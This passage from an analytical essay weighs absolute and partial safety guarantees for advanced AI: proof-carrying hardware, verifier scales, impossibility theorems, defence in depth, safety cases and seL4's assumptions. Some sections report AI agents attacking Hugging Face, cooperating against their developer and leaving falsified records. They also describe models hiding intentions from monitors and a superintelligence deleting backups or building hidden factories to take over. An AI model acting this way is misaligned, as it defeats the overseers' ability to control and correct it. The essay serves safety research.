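The expiry matters because owners could otherwise save up tokens. Suppose a token permits 10^21 operations and a chip performs 10^15 a second. Each token then lasts 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days. An owner with a hundred spare tokens could keep a chip running for three years after the regulator tried to stop it. If tokens expired after an hour, the chip would stop within an hour of the regulator withholding new ones. But an hour's failure at the regulator would also stop any such chips that hospitals relied on, which would make the regulator a target for attackers who wanted to cause chaos.

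The clock and the GPS receiver have to be trustworthy too. An owner could put the chip in a shielded room and broadcast false satellite signals to it. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest combining several sensors and checking that they agree, but they list provably valid sensors and a usable theory of provably compliant hardware among the unsolved problems. They cite Apple's Secure Enclave and Intel's Software Guard Extensions, which protect keys and data inside ordinary processors, as existing technology in this direction.

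Of the prototypes described above, Wang and colleagues' comes closest to a chip that runs only certified code, because it refuses to load an altered program. However, it checks a signature showing who approved the program, rather than a proof of what the program can do, so it will run a dangerous program if a careless official signs it.

Such hardware also constrains everyone only if its use is mandatory. Tegmark and Omohundro want the law to require it of every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware. Such a law wouldn't affect chips people already own, or models small enough to run on a laptop. The largest models are easier to control, since running many copies takes many advanced chips.

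### Secure programs and harmless programs

Tegmark and Omohundro would also secure the other systems that an attacker needs. They discuss a scenario from the Center for AI Safety in which a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it, and spreads it with drones. They would require a proof of safety from the design program, the chips that run it, the DNA synthesiser and the drones. The group would have to get past every check, so a single sound one would stop the attack.

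Critics object that proving a program secure is different from proving it harmless. Suppose engineers have proved that an AI agent's software does only what its specification allows, even under attack. The agent then sends ordinary queries to a remote database server, and they trigger an unknown bug that wipes the server's data. The proof was correct, but it covered only the agent's software, not the server.

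To rule this out, the engineers would need a formal description of every system that the agent might contact, including bugs that nobody has found. They could instead prove that the agent never affects anything, but then it would be useless. Proving that one server is secure is easier because the proof only has to cover every possible query to a program whose code the engineers have. To prove that an agent is harmless, they have to account for every server it might contact, and they will never see most of those servers' code. Living things are even harder to describe formally because they have no source code.

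Omohundro wants engineers to design infrastructure from the start so that they can prove it secure, rather than try to prove arbitrary programs harmless. The infrastructure would refuse any request from an AI unless the request came with a proof that it obeys the rules. In the example, engineers would prove that no sequence of queries can wipe the database server's data, and they wouldn't have to prove anything about the agent.

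Designing a new server to withstand every query seems a good answer, but it doesn't protect old servers with bugs, and Omohundro accepts that systems designed without verification in mind will be open to attack for some time. The approach also fails for targets that nobody can redesign. Engineers can't make the human body withstand every virus, so for biological attacks the proof has to cover an earlier step, such as synthesis.

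### Action outside the protected infrastructure

Even if every bank, laboratory and data centre were secure, an AI might build its own facilities, where it would not need to provide a proof. Starting with a few capable robots, it could set up mines and factories underground, or even away from Earth, and let them multiply until it had whatever it needed to take over.

Omohundro hopes that every AI will eventually run on a single proven infrastructure. To find any that don't, he suggests networks of sensors that provably transmit nothing unless they detect a specified situation. A country might allow such sensors on its territory because it could verify that they weren't spying on anything else, and the parties to a treaty could then use them to search for hidden AI systems. He admits that he doesn't yet understand well how this would work.

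Secure infrastructure would still make the hidden factory harder to build. Before the AI could make its own chips, robots and energy, it would have to buy or steal them from suppliers that might demand a proof. This could delay or expose the AI, but it isn't a guarantee, because the first robots might come from a supplier that nobody had thought to protect. A single infrastructure for all AI would also give enormous power to whoever set its rules, which again raises the problem of who gets a vote.

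Omohundro thinks the transition to this end state is the most dangerous period and may involve great hardship and loss of life. The AI progress that he expects to make formal verification easy also makes it easier to find bugs in the systems that people haven't replaced yet. An attacker needs only one such bug, while defenders have to persuade thousands of owners to replace software that appears to work. Tegmark and Omohundro would start with nuclear weapons and dangerous biological laboratories, followed by AI chips, the factories that make them and their supply chains. This order first protects the places where one break-in could kill the most people, but leaves the old database server exposed until near the end.

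## Absolute and partial guarantees

Until owners have replaced their old systems, people will have to rely on a few systems with proofs and many without. The danger depends on whether partial guarantees give useful protection. An absolute guarantee is a proof that a stated failure cannot happen, given the stated assumptions. A partial guarantee may allow a small probability of failure, expire after some time, or cover only certain harms or adversaries.

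The proof about the two motors is absolute, but it covers only one failure. Even the most ambitious advocates would start with limited proofs like this one. The disagreement is about whether it is safe to rely on a system that has a small known chance of failing, or on one whose safety nobody has proved at all.

### The argument that only a proof will do

Tegmark and Omohundro argue for proofs in three steps:

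1. If a safety property of a finite system has no proof, there is some way to violate it.
2. A sufficiently powerful AGI may well find that way.
3. If the AGI is malicious, or a malicious person controls it, it will exploit the flaw.

The first step relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that a safety property with no proof must fail in at least one situation that fits the axioms. That situation may not be the real one. Suppose the axioms describe the motors' control program but leave out how motor B is wired. Nobody can then prove that the shaft survives, because the axioms also fit a machine with B wired backwards. The electrician may still have wired B correctly, so the missing proof shows only that the description is incomplete.

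If the axioms describe a finite machine completely, every true property of the machine has a proof, but even the shortest proof may be too long to write down. A machine with 300 bits of memory has 2^300 possible states, or about 2 × 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For some true properties, there may be no proof much shorter than checking every state.

The second step fails for a digital lock that opens to a random 256-bit key. A stranger could guess the key, so nobody can prove that a stranger will never open the lock. But a guess succeeds about once in 10^77 tries, and if the key is truly random and the lock has no other weakness, a superintelligence can't guess any better than a child can. Everyone can therefore know that a violation exists without any adversary being able to use it. In practice, Tegmark and Omohundro accept some guarantees that are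 not absolute. Their own design relies on keys like this, and the problems they want researchers to solve include how to prove that bad outcomes have probabilities below specified limits.

The third step ignores whether an attack is worth carrying out. A thief won't spend $10,000 to steal $500, and he may leave a flaw alone if using it would probably get him caught. These considerations matter less to a superintelligence, which might want access more than money and might not fear punishment. But some attacks take a lot of resources no matter who carries them out. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that an adversary who uses enough energy can destroy any hardware. They propose a network that keeps working when it loses a device, and devices that erase their secret keys when they detect tampering. They acknowledge that an attacker could trigger the erasure deliberately to disable devices, but they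 would accept that harm to prevent a worse one.

A weaker argument survives these objections. If a system has no proof, its defenders don't know whether it has a flaw that someone could find, and a much more intelligent adversary may find one first. Defenders also have no record of past attacks by a superintelligence to estimate the risk from. This is a strong reason to want proofs where one failure would be fatal, but it doesn't show that an adversary will break every system without a proof.

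### The scale of verifiers

Dalrymple and colleagues take a more permissive view. They compare AI with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of engineering later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade, without anyone having to prove that a bridge could never fall. Regulators could similarly set a limit on how many AI accidents of each size they will tolerate per year, and require developers to show that they will stay below it. The comparison is less reassuring where there is an adversary, who, unlike the wind, can look for a system's weakest point.

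They grade verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Results of improvised tests |
| 2 | Results of a standard set of tests, comparable across systems |
| 3 | Results of tests that a program generates at random from a template |
| 4 | Results of an automated attack that adapts to the system's responses |
| 5 | The same, but the attack also uses the system's internal states |
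| 6 | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | The same, starting where failures seem most likely |
| 8 | The same, with a formula for how much remains uncovered at any time |
| 9 | A bound that the true probability of failure cannot exceed |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a strong guarantee requires level 8 or above. Suppose a system takes a 64-bit input and a verifier tries a billion inputs per second, so trying them all would take about 585 years. If a level 7 verifier stopped after one year, its operators would know only that it would have finished eventually. At level 8 they would also know that more than 99.8% of the inputs remained untested. They could use that result, though bad, to decide whether to deploy the system.

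Level 8 is still a weak guarantee against an adversary. If the verifier had covered 99.9% of the inputs, about 2 × 10^16 would remain unchecked, and an attacker needs only one that works. Level 9 is much more useful because it puts an upper bound on the probability of failure. An absolute guarantee is a level 9 guarantee with a bound of zero, relative to the world model.

Their formal definition of guaranteed safe AI is looser than this because it also allows "asymptotic" guarantees, which become exact only as computation grows without limit, and "other comparable assurance". They consider verifiers at levels 6 and 7 too weak for a strong guarantee, but under this definition a developer could use one to call a system guaranteed safe.

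### Small probabilities and many attempts

Suppose a filter has a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing each harmful request, independently of the others. The chance that it stops 10,000 in a row is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%.

Dalrymple and colleagues apply the same calculation to errors in a world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With an ε of one in a million, this bound falls to 37% after a million steps. An AI system that acted ten times a second would reach that point in about 28 hours. To keep the total risk below 1% over a million steps, the designers would need an ε of about one in 100 million.

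Repetition also limits what testing can show. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car that averages one failure per million miles would still have a 37% chance of passing the test. To establish that the rate is lower with 95% confidence, the car would have to drive about three million miles without a failure. The result would still apply only to similar roads and drivers, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that other people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them.

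In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, a 2025 post on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak measures reliability in "nines". Commercial aviation has about seven, since roughly one flight in 16 million has a fatal accident, but it took 50 years to cut deaths per kilometre about a hundredfold. Barak wants developers to be able to reach as many nines of compliance as the stakes require by spending more on safety, and admits that nobody yet knows how. An AI service as reliable as aviation that handled a billion requests a day would still fail about 60 times a day, which would be excellent if the failures were rude answers but terrible if any of them could start a pandemic.

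All these calculations treat failures as random, but an adversary searches for them. An attacker who finds one phrasing that the filter misses can use it every time, so the filter's miss rate for him is 100%. With his own copy of the filter, he can find that phrasing before sending any requests. A misaligned AI could similarly search a world model for errors. If a model of an electricity grid is accurate except when a heatwave coincides with a particular fault, the AI could wait for a heatwave and cause the fault.

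Some probabilistic guarantees hold against an adversary who searches for weaknesses. The chance of guessing a random 256-bit key is the same for everyone, because the uncertainty comes from the defender's secret and not from assumptions about what the attacker will try. More generally, if the chance of failure on each attempt is at most ε, whatever the attacker does and whatever he has learned from earlier attempts, then the chance of any failure in n attempts is at most nε, even if the attempts are not independent. An average failure rate over past requests doesn't meet that condition, so a defender who has only an average can't use this bound against an intelligent attacker.

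### Impossibility results

If a theorem ruled out absolute guarantees for advanced AI, people could hope only for partial ones. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) claim to prove such a theorem in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. Their argument builds on Alan Turing's proof that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

For any program T that has no contact with the outside world, and any input I, we can write a new program that runs T on I and then carries out an instruction that harms people. The new program harms people if and only if T stops on I. An algorithm that could always tell whether a program will harm people could therefore always tell whether T stops on I. Turing proved that this is impossible, so there is no such algorithm.

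This result is about programs in general. To apply it to a single AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can run any program, that the state of the world could present it with any program, and that at least one of its available instructions harms people. They conclude that nobody can do better than an "arbitrarily small, yet positive" error rate.

CSER, a Cambridge research centre, replied to Alfonseca and colleagues in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras's theorem. Similarly, engineers want to verify the particular program they have written, and they can write it to make this easier. CSER acknowledges that Alfonseca and colleagues tried to rule out this reply by assuming that a superintelligence runs arbitrary programs, but answers that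 engineers could build an AI that doesn't.

That answer is correct, but it could mean giving up an AI agent that writes and runs its own programs, which is very useful. Engineers have other ways around the theorem, such as requiring proof-carrying code, though this blocks some harmless programs. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as blocking harmful programs while allowing all others, so their theorem doesn't cover a system that blocks some harmless programs as a precaution. The theorem also doesn't show that some harm must get through, because the errors could all be false alarms.

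A gate also avoids the theorem, because it doesn't have to predict what a program will do. In the proof, T runs harmlessly and only the instruction at the end does harm. A gate that blocks that instruction works whether or not T ever stops, but it still has to recognise the instruction as harmful.

Alfonseca and colleagues also argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty couldn't do its job under such restrictions. This is a prediction about usefulness, not part of the theorem. The verified seL4 microkernel is some evidence against it, since a kernel's guarantees have to hold whatever programs its users load. But seL4's proofs cover only the kernel, not what those programs do to the world. CSER concedes that complexity may prevent people from predicting an AI's effects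 in practice, even if nothing prevents it in principle.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity. Hasan represents an AI system's input, its output and the safety policy as one string, and concludes that any fixed verifier has a level of complexity beyond which it cannot certify every string that complies with the policy.

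His theorem is narrower than this conclusion. He proves that, for large enough n, a verifier can't prove, for any particular string, that it both complies and has complexity greater than n. Only the claim about complexity causes the difficulty. If a verifier could prove such claims for large n, a short program could search through all its proofs until it found one, then print the string. This would contradict the proof that the string has no short program.

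Proving only that a string complies with a policy can be easy, no matter how complex the string is. Suppose the policy is that a string must contain an even number of 1s. Half of all strings comply, and most of these are as complex as strings of their length can be. A verifier can certify any of them by counting its 1s. Real policies may be much harder to check, but not because the strings have high Kolmogorov complexity.

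Hasan recommends proof-carrying systems, in which each output comes with its own proof. This is sensible and close to what Tegmark and Omohundro want, but it doesn't follow from his conclusion. If there really were compliant outputs that a fixed verifier could never certify, attaching proofs to them wouldn't help, because the same verifier would have to accept those proofs.

The two papers give a good reason not to expect a safety checker that always returns the right answer for any AI, but they don't show that absolute guarantees are impossible for a system that engineers have designed for verification.

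### Layers and alarms

The best argument for partial guarantees is that defenders can combine them, so that an attack has to get past several different safeguards. Barak expects AI safety to need this defence in depth, as computer security does, because he doubts that any single insight will solve the problem. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities in AI safety, is organised around defence in depth.

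An intelligent attacker can make safeguards fail together, so a defender can't just multiply their failure rates. But an attack that has to beat every layer is never more likely to succeed than an attack on the strongest layer alone. Suppose engineers prove that one layer fails with probability at most one in a million, whatever the adversary does. If every attack has to pass through that layer, the same bound applies to the whole defence, even if the other layers are useless. Unproved layers are still worth having, because they may stop an attack that violates the proof's assumptions.

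OpenAI adopted this approach more fully after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) concludes from the incident that developers should not rely on sandboxing (isolating a program from other systems) alone to contain highly capable models. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. During training, when it is less sure that a model is aligned, it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring. Once a model has wider access, alignment and controls on the surrounding system matter more. None of these layers has been proven to work, and the failure of current models to escape is weak evidence that stronger ones would also fail.

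Barak argues that detection matters more than prevention for the most dangerous kinds of misuse. He quotes a former colleague's saying that alarms, not locks, keep burglars away. A person who wants to build a biological weapon won't give up just because a model refuses to help, and may turn to published papers, other people or other models. If nine in ten people who ask a certain biology question have good reasons, a refusal also denies all nine an answer, while an alarm only takes some of an investigator's time.

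Detection also makes each additional query a risk for the attacker. He has to avoid the alarm every time, whereas if the system only refuses, he can keep trying until one query succeeds. If a project takes 100 queries and each has an independent 5% chance of exposing him, his chance of finishing undetected is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

As with a filter, an attacker who understands the alarm may be able to avoid it. Inspecting a random sample of conversations makes this harder, because he can't predict which ones will be chosen, but the inspectors still have to recognise a dangerous conversation, which is difficult if he splits the task into parts. Barak also acknowledges that monitoring is in tension with privacy, and that governments could use it to control their populations.

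An alarm is useful only if someone can respond in time. There is usually time to respond to a human misuser, who may need months to turn information into a weapon, but a superintelligence could finish its attack before anyone read the alert.

Barak is more optimistic than most advocates of provable safety about surviving such an adversary. He argues that the damage a hostile agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. North Korea, with its nuclear weapons, could perhaps have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is poor and isolated. He thinks well-behaved AI systems can keep hostile ones in check if they have far more computing power, much as police and armies restrain criminals and rogue states. He concedes that people would be doomed if there were only one superintelligence and it wanted to destroy them.

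This argument assumes that most of the powerful AI systems are on the defenders' side. If they are copies of one model, or come from companies that use similar training methods, they may all have the same hidden fault. OpenAI's agents worked together to attack Hugging Face, which is some evidence that AI systems may cooperate against their developer's wishes. Having more computing power also doesn't help equally against every attack. Defenders might design a vaccine within hours of an outbreak but would still have to manufacture and distribute it.

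Narrow proofs can also reduce danger, even if the rest of the programme is delayed or fails. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that people keep discovering embarrassing flaws in basic software such as Secure Shell, a program for logging in to other computers. If engineers proved that nobody could get past it without valid credentials, they would close one route for stealing AI systems.

### Safety cases

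Developers need a way to judge whether a mixture of proofs, tests and alarms is good enough. Other industries use safety cases, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For the bank whose AI agent pays suppliers, a safety case might claim that no money will reach a stranger. The bank could support this claim with a proof that the payment program rejects unlisted recipients, test results for the hardware that runs the program, and records showing that two employees approve each change to the list. A critic can challenge each part separately, for example by asking what happens if the two employees collude.

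In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. By November it had introduced a safety case process and reported that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

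A safety case is more flexible than a proof because it can include evidence about things that nobody can formalise. This flexibility also makes it easier to get wrong, especially when the company that wants to release the model writes the case. OpenAI's internal safety group and a committee of its foundation's board may review the company's decisions, but unlike a mechanical proof checker, they could be influenced by what the company wants.

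A misaligned AI could also corrupt the evidence. OpenAI's monitoring works best when a model writes down its intentions, such as cheating on a test, and a model might learn to leave them out. OpenAI tests how well its monitors can read a model's intentions, which should help with present models. The concern is not just theoretical, since METR found falsified records in the Hugging Face incident. Tegmark and Omohundro's argument is most persuasive when an adversary can influence the evidence, because a safety case should then depend as much as possible on evidence the adversary can't fake, and a checked proof is the best example.

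### Which adversary and which harm

Partial guarantees work best against human misuse that people can undo. If a bank's filter lets through a $500 fraud once in every 10,000 payments, fraud costs five cents per payment on average. The bank can refund the victims, repair the filter and perhaps find the thief. A proof that cost more than five cents per payment would be a poor investment, unless the thief could repeat the fraud faster than the bank could respond.

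A small chance of failure is much harder to accept when the misuse can't be undone, as with the release of an engineered virus. If 20 groups each had an independent 1% chance of success, there would be about an 18% chance that at least one would succeed. But human attackers still have to buy materials, do laboratory work and avoid attention for months, so a narrow absolute guarantee, such as a synthesiser that provably refuses listed sequences, works well alongside alarms for threats not on the list.

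A superintelligent adversary makes it harder to tell which harms are reversible. An administrator can normally fix a stolen password by issuing a new one. A superintelligence might use the password to delete the backups, falsify the logs and lock out the administrator, so that nobody could reverse anything it did next. The best use of an absolute guarantee may therefore be to protect the means of recovery. If engineers could prove that no signal from the AI can alter the backups or disable the off switch, people could accept weaker guarantees about many other parts of the system.

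The case for absolute guarantees is strongest when a superintelligence could do irreversible harm. Nobody can estimate its chance of finding a flaw, it may get many attempts, and people may not survive its first success. Any fixed risk also accumulates, so a 1% chance of catastrophe each year leaves a 37% chance of getting through a century.

A proof may not be available in time, and people would then have to choose between a partial guarantee and none. A partial guarantee could still be enough if people used the time it gave them to strengthen it. If the risk were 1% in the first year and halved every year after that, the total risk would never exceed 2%. To keep halving the risk, defenders would have to improve their safeguards faster than the adversary improved its attacks.

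## The assumptions a proof rests on

Even a proof that puts the risk at zero does so only while its assumptions are true. A safety theorem has the form "if A₁, A₂, … and Aₙ are all true, the system is safe". The system can then fail only if at least one assumption is false, so the chance of failure is at most:

P(A₁ is false) + P(A₂ is false) + … + P(Aₙ is false)

If a proof rests on ten assumptions that are each 99.9% likely to hold, the chance that at least one is false is at most 1%. A more careful proof from the same assumptions won't lower this bound. An adversary can also raise the chance of failure by picking the weakest assumption and trying to make it false.

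Engineers cannot eliminate every assumption, because a proof is about a mathematical model, and an adversary can attack whatever the model leaves out. The proof about the two motors, for example, left out the wiring. The best-documented list of such omissions comes from seL4, the verified microkernel.

### What the seL4 proof covers

A kernel controls which programs can use which parts of a computer's memory and which devices. seL4's developers specified how their kernel should behave and proved that every step its C code can take matches a step that the specification allows. Moon and Varshney's proof about an AI agent's gate has the same structure. Klein (2009) explains that the seL4 model lets users' programs change any memory they can reach in any way, so the proof covers programs that are "benign, buggy, or malicious". So if the assumptions hold, no program can crash the kernel or trap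 it in an endless loop. Later proofs showed that the kernel stops programs from changing or reading one another's data without permission. On some processors, the proofs also cover the machine code that the compiler produces.

Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* reports that in 2009 the kernel had 8,700 lines of C, of which the team had verified 7,500. The proof ran to 200,000 lines, about 27 for each verified line. People wrote it by hand and a machine checked it. Klein puts the effort at about 20 person-years, nine of which went into general tools and methods, and estimates that a similar kernel would take six. Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code before verification began in earnest, and verification found another 144.

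The seL4 project reports that in more than 15 years of use, nobody has found a place where the verified code departs from its specification. Over the same period, the project's developers found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel. This difference is good evidence that the proof helped, since both kinds of code are in the same kernel.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the developers took for granted. The main items are:

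| Assumption | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| The hand-written assembly code is correct (about 340 lines on ARM processors) | This code controls entry to and exit from the kernel, and may contain ordinary bugs |
| The hardware works as the model predicts | A chip may be faulty, or someone may have tampered with it |
| The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly | The model leaves out most of the details of how caches behave |
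| The boot code (about 1,200 lines) starts the kernel correctly | The main proof applies only after this code has run |
| No device writes to memory that it shouldn't | A malicious network card could overwrite the kernel |
| The model includes every channel through which secrets could leak | A program may infer a secret from how long an operation takes |

The developers know that the last assumption is false, because their model leaves out timing. This assumption matters only for the secrecy proof, which therefore covers only the channels in the model. They also warn that even with a mathematical proof, "there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world".

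### Attacks from the layer below

Computer memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell. If a program repeatedly accesses certain cells, it can disturb the charge in neighbouring cells until a bit flips. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets a program change data it has no permission to access, using only permitted instructions. In the motor controller, it could change the stored direction of motor A from forward to reverse when no order has arrived. The proof rests on the assumption that a stored number stays the same until the program changes it.

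Omohundro uses the Rowhammer attack to show how engineers layer their models. In chip design, a model of digital circuits rests on a model of their physical layout, which rests on the physics of electric fields and materials. Engineers can normally work with one layer without considering the one below, but attackers have used Rowhammer to exploit the lower layers and extract cryptographic keys. Omohundro wrote in 2024 that denser memory had made the problem worse and that attackers were defeating the countermeasures.

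His proposed solution starts with a formal model of the electrical effect, from which engineers would derive every pattern of memory access that can flip a bit. AI would then rewrite programs so that they provably never produce those patterns. This would protect a computer only if it ran nothing but programs that had gone through this process, since an attacker is unlikely to submit his own program for rewriting. Tegmark and Omohundro's chips, which run only certified code, would enforce this restriction.

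Verified software also depends on the software it runs on. Lean is a language for writing both programs and machine-checked proofs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how testing a verified compression program with many generated inputs revealed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs.

A more worrying example is Caliptra, a root of trust (the part of a chip that checks other software before letting it run). Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that AI found a flaw in Caliptra's update process that could let it run unverified firmware. Provably compliant hardware would need a root of trust, and an attacker who got past it wouldn't have to refute any proof about the programs it was supposed to check.

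### Proofs about the world

Critics of provable safety argue that assumptions become much harder to justify outside a computer. They give the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had used a verification tool to show that the landing software would not fail because of a bug in its code. They had not proved that the rover would land, or even that a transistor wouldn't burn out on the way. About half of Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

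The critics also ask why nobody has proved that a self-driving car won't crash or that a drone can't hurt anyone. Such a proof would be worth a fortune, so its absence suggests that it is impractical. Omohundro accepts that the neglect of formal methods is some evidence that they are difficult to use. But he argues that verification has been too laborious except when the stakes were high, and that AI is about to make it easy just as attackers become more dangerous. This explains well why most software is unverified, but it works less well for cars. Carmakers already use formal verification on parts of their software, but they lack an accurate model of the road and everyone on it.

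Omohundro's stronger argument is that engineers already have precise models of many physical parts, such as gears, springs and steel beams. They derived these models from physics and experiment, and use them to calculate when a part will fail. He wants engineers to put the models into a proof assistant and prove bounds on the chance of failure.

The critics reply that a model is useless without measurements of the starting conditions, and that we can't get these measurements for living things. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, mapping a whole brain would produce about 1.4 million petabytes.

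A proof doesn't always need such detail, as one of Omohundro's examples shows. A weight on an ideal spring has energy ½mv² + ½kx², where m is its mass, v its speed, k the stiffness of the spring and x its distance from its rest position. The total energy E stays constant and neither term can be negative, so x can never exceed √(2E/k). If k is 100 newtons per metre and E is at most half a joule, an engineer can prove, without measuring the weight's position or speed, that it will never move more than 10 centimetres from its rest position.

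The method works when someone can find a quantity like energy that limits what the system can do. Nobody knows of one that would limit the effects of a new virus on a human body. The calculation also assumes that nobody pushes the weight, which an adversary might do.

A more general approach is to replace each unknown number with a range and prove that the result is safe for every value in it. The calculated ranges can become too wide to be useful. If x lies between 0 and 1, a crude calculation puts x − x between −1 and 1, because it ignores that both xs are the same number. Splitting the range in half and treating each half separately narrows the answer to between −0.5 and 0.5, and better methods give the exact answer, 0. Omohundro expects AI to get much better at this.

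Dalrymple and colleagues want the uncertainty in world models to be explicit, and they point out that every other safety method needs assumptions too. A company that releases a model because it passed tests assumes that the tests resemble real use, whether or not anyone has written this down. Writing an assumption down lets other people check it but doesn't make it true, and even a small error at each step of a world model can weaken a guarantee over a long run.

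### Does known physics close the gap?

Omohundro's case relies partly on how much physicists already know. He cites the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that quantum field theory and general relativity account for everything in ordinary human experience. They don't fully cover extreme places such as black holes, or energies above about 10^11 electronvolts. A chemical bond involves fewer than 10 electronvolts. The Large Hadron Collider reaches 1.3 × 10^13 electronvolts, but it needs 27 kilometres of superconducting magnets. An adversary would therefore find it very hard to use physics outside these theories to attack a device.

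Sceptics answer that nobody can use quantum field theory to predict everyday events. Physicists who had never seen water freeze couldn't work out from the theory how it freezes under pressure. Engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and fluids, and correct them by experiment. Defenders of the theory reply that physicists know what each approximation leaves out and can do a more exact calculation when they need to. They expect that a computer of unlimited power could calculate the freezing point of water correctly from the known laws alone. But one of these defenders suspected that the sceptics were right about formal verification.

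Rowhammer suggests that the sceptics have the stronger case about proofs. The digital model of memory left out an electrical effect that known physics already allowed. A complete fundamental theory limits what a superintelligence could discover about nature, but it doesn't guarantee that an engineer's simplified model includes every effect that matters. Omohundro himself makes a similar point when he warns that an adversary could invalidate a correct theory of how steel beams bend by tampering with their manufacture. He wants the models to include such weaknesses, which requires someone to think of them first.

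### Is this the machine in the proof?

Suppose a laboratory buys a DNA synthesiser that comes with a valid proof of safety. Critics ask how the laboratory would know that its machine matches the one described in the proof. A hidden circuit or a manufacturing defect would make the two differ. Checking every transistor might mean taking the machine apart, and whoever checked them would learn enough about the design to attack it.

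Tegmark and Omohundro propose tamper detection. A trusted inspector examines the machine and seals it with a secret key inside. Sensors erase the key if anyone opens the case. To check the machine later, the laboratory sends it a fresh random number, and the machine signs the number with its key. A machine that has been opened can no longer sign, so one inspection can remain useful for years.

A machine can produce a valid signature even if the inspector missed a fault or an attacker found a way past the sensors. A fake machine could also return a valid signature by passing the laboratory's random number to a genuine machine elsewhere and relaying the reply, unless something ties the reply to the machine being tested. The critics conclude that proofs about physical machines will always need intensive, continuous inspection, but tamper detection could make inspections less frequent.

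The same problem arises with an AI model on someone else's server, where a customer can't normally tell which model replied. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters. A proof for a request of about a thousand tokens is less than 19 megabytes, and a customer can check it in about 17 seconds. Generating replies this way takes about 72 times as much computing as normal, which is far too much for everyday use but might be acceptable for spot checks.

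FlashProve exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and running code, and the team doesn't guarantee that all three match. It also shows only which model replied. A customer would need a separate proof that the model was safe, and nobody has one for large language models.

### Cheap proofs and scarce specifications

The critics expected AI to help with proving theorems but much less with modelling the world. They argued that an AI as capable as a human expert would only add to the millions of hours that experts had already spent on physics and biology. They thought only a superintelligence could help enough, and that its help would come too late.

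The first half of this has turned out to be true, to a degree few people would have predicted. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that in September 2026 a research version of Claude turned the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, with only occasional human guidance. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude's help. The hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, had been open since 1859.

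Two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis a day later. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they ran several independent checkers, two of which have been proved unable to accept a false proof. They also checked an inert copy, in case the original files contained malicious code. These precautions were reasonable, given the bug in Lean's own checker that, according to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* (2026), briefly let through a false solution to another famous problem that summer.

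The two organisations certified both the theorem's statement and its proof. Mathematicians had agreed for more than a century on how to state the Riemann Hypothesis, but a software company that wants a proof usually has to write its own statement of what is to be proved.

AI has also progressed quickly on software proofs. In March, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) illustrated language models' difficulty with such proofs using a theorem from seL4 that people had proved in three steps. By July, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reported that general coding agents did better than specialised proving systems. It attributes the rarity of verified software to the effort of writing proofs by hand.

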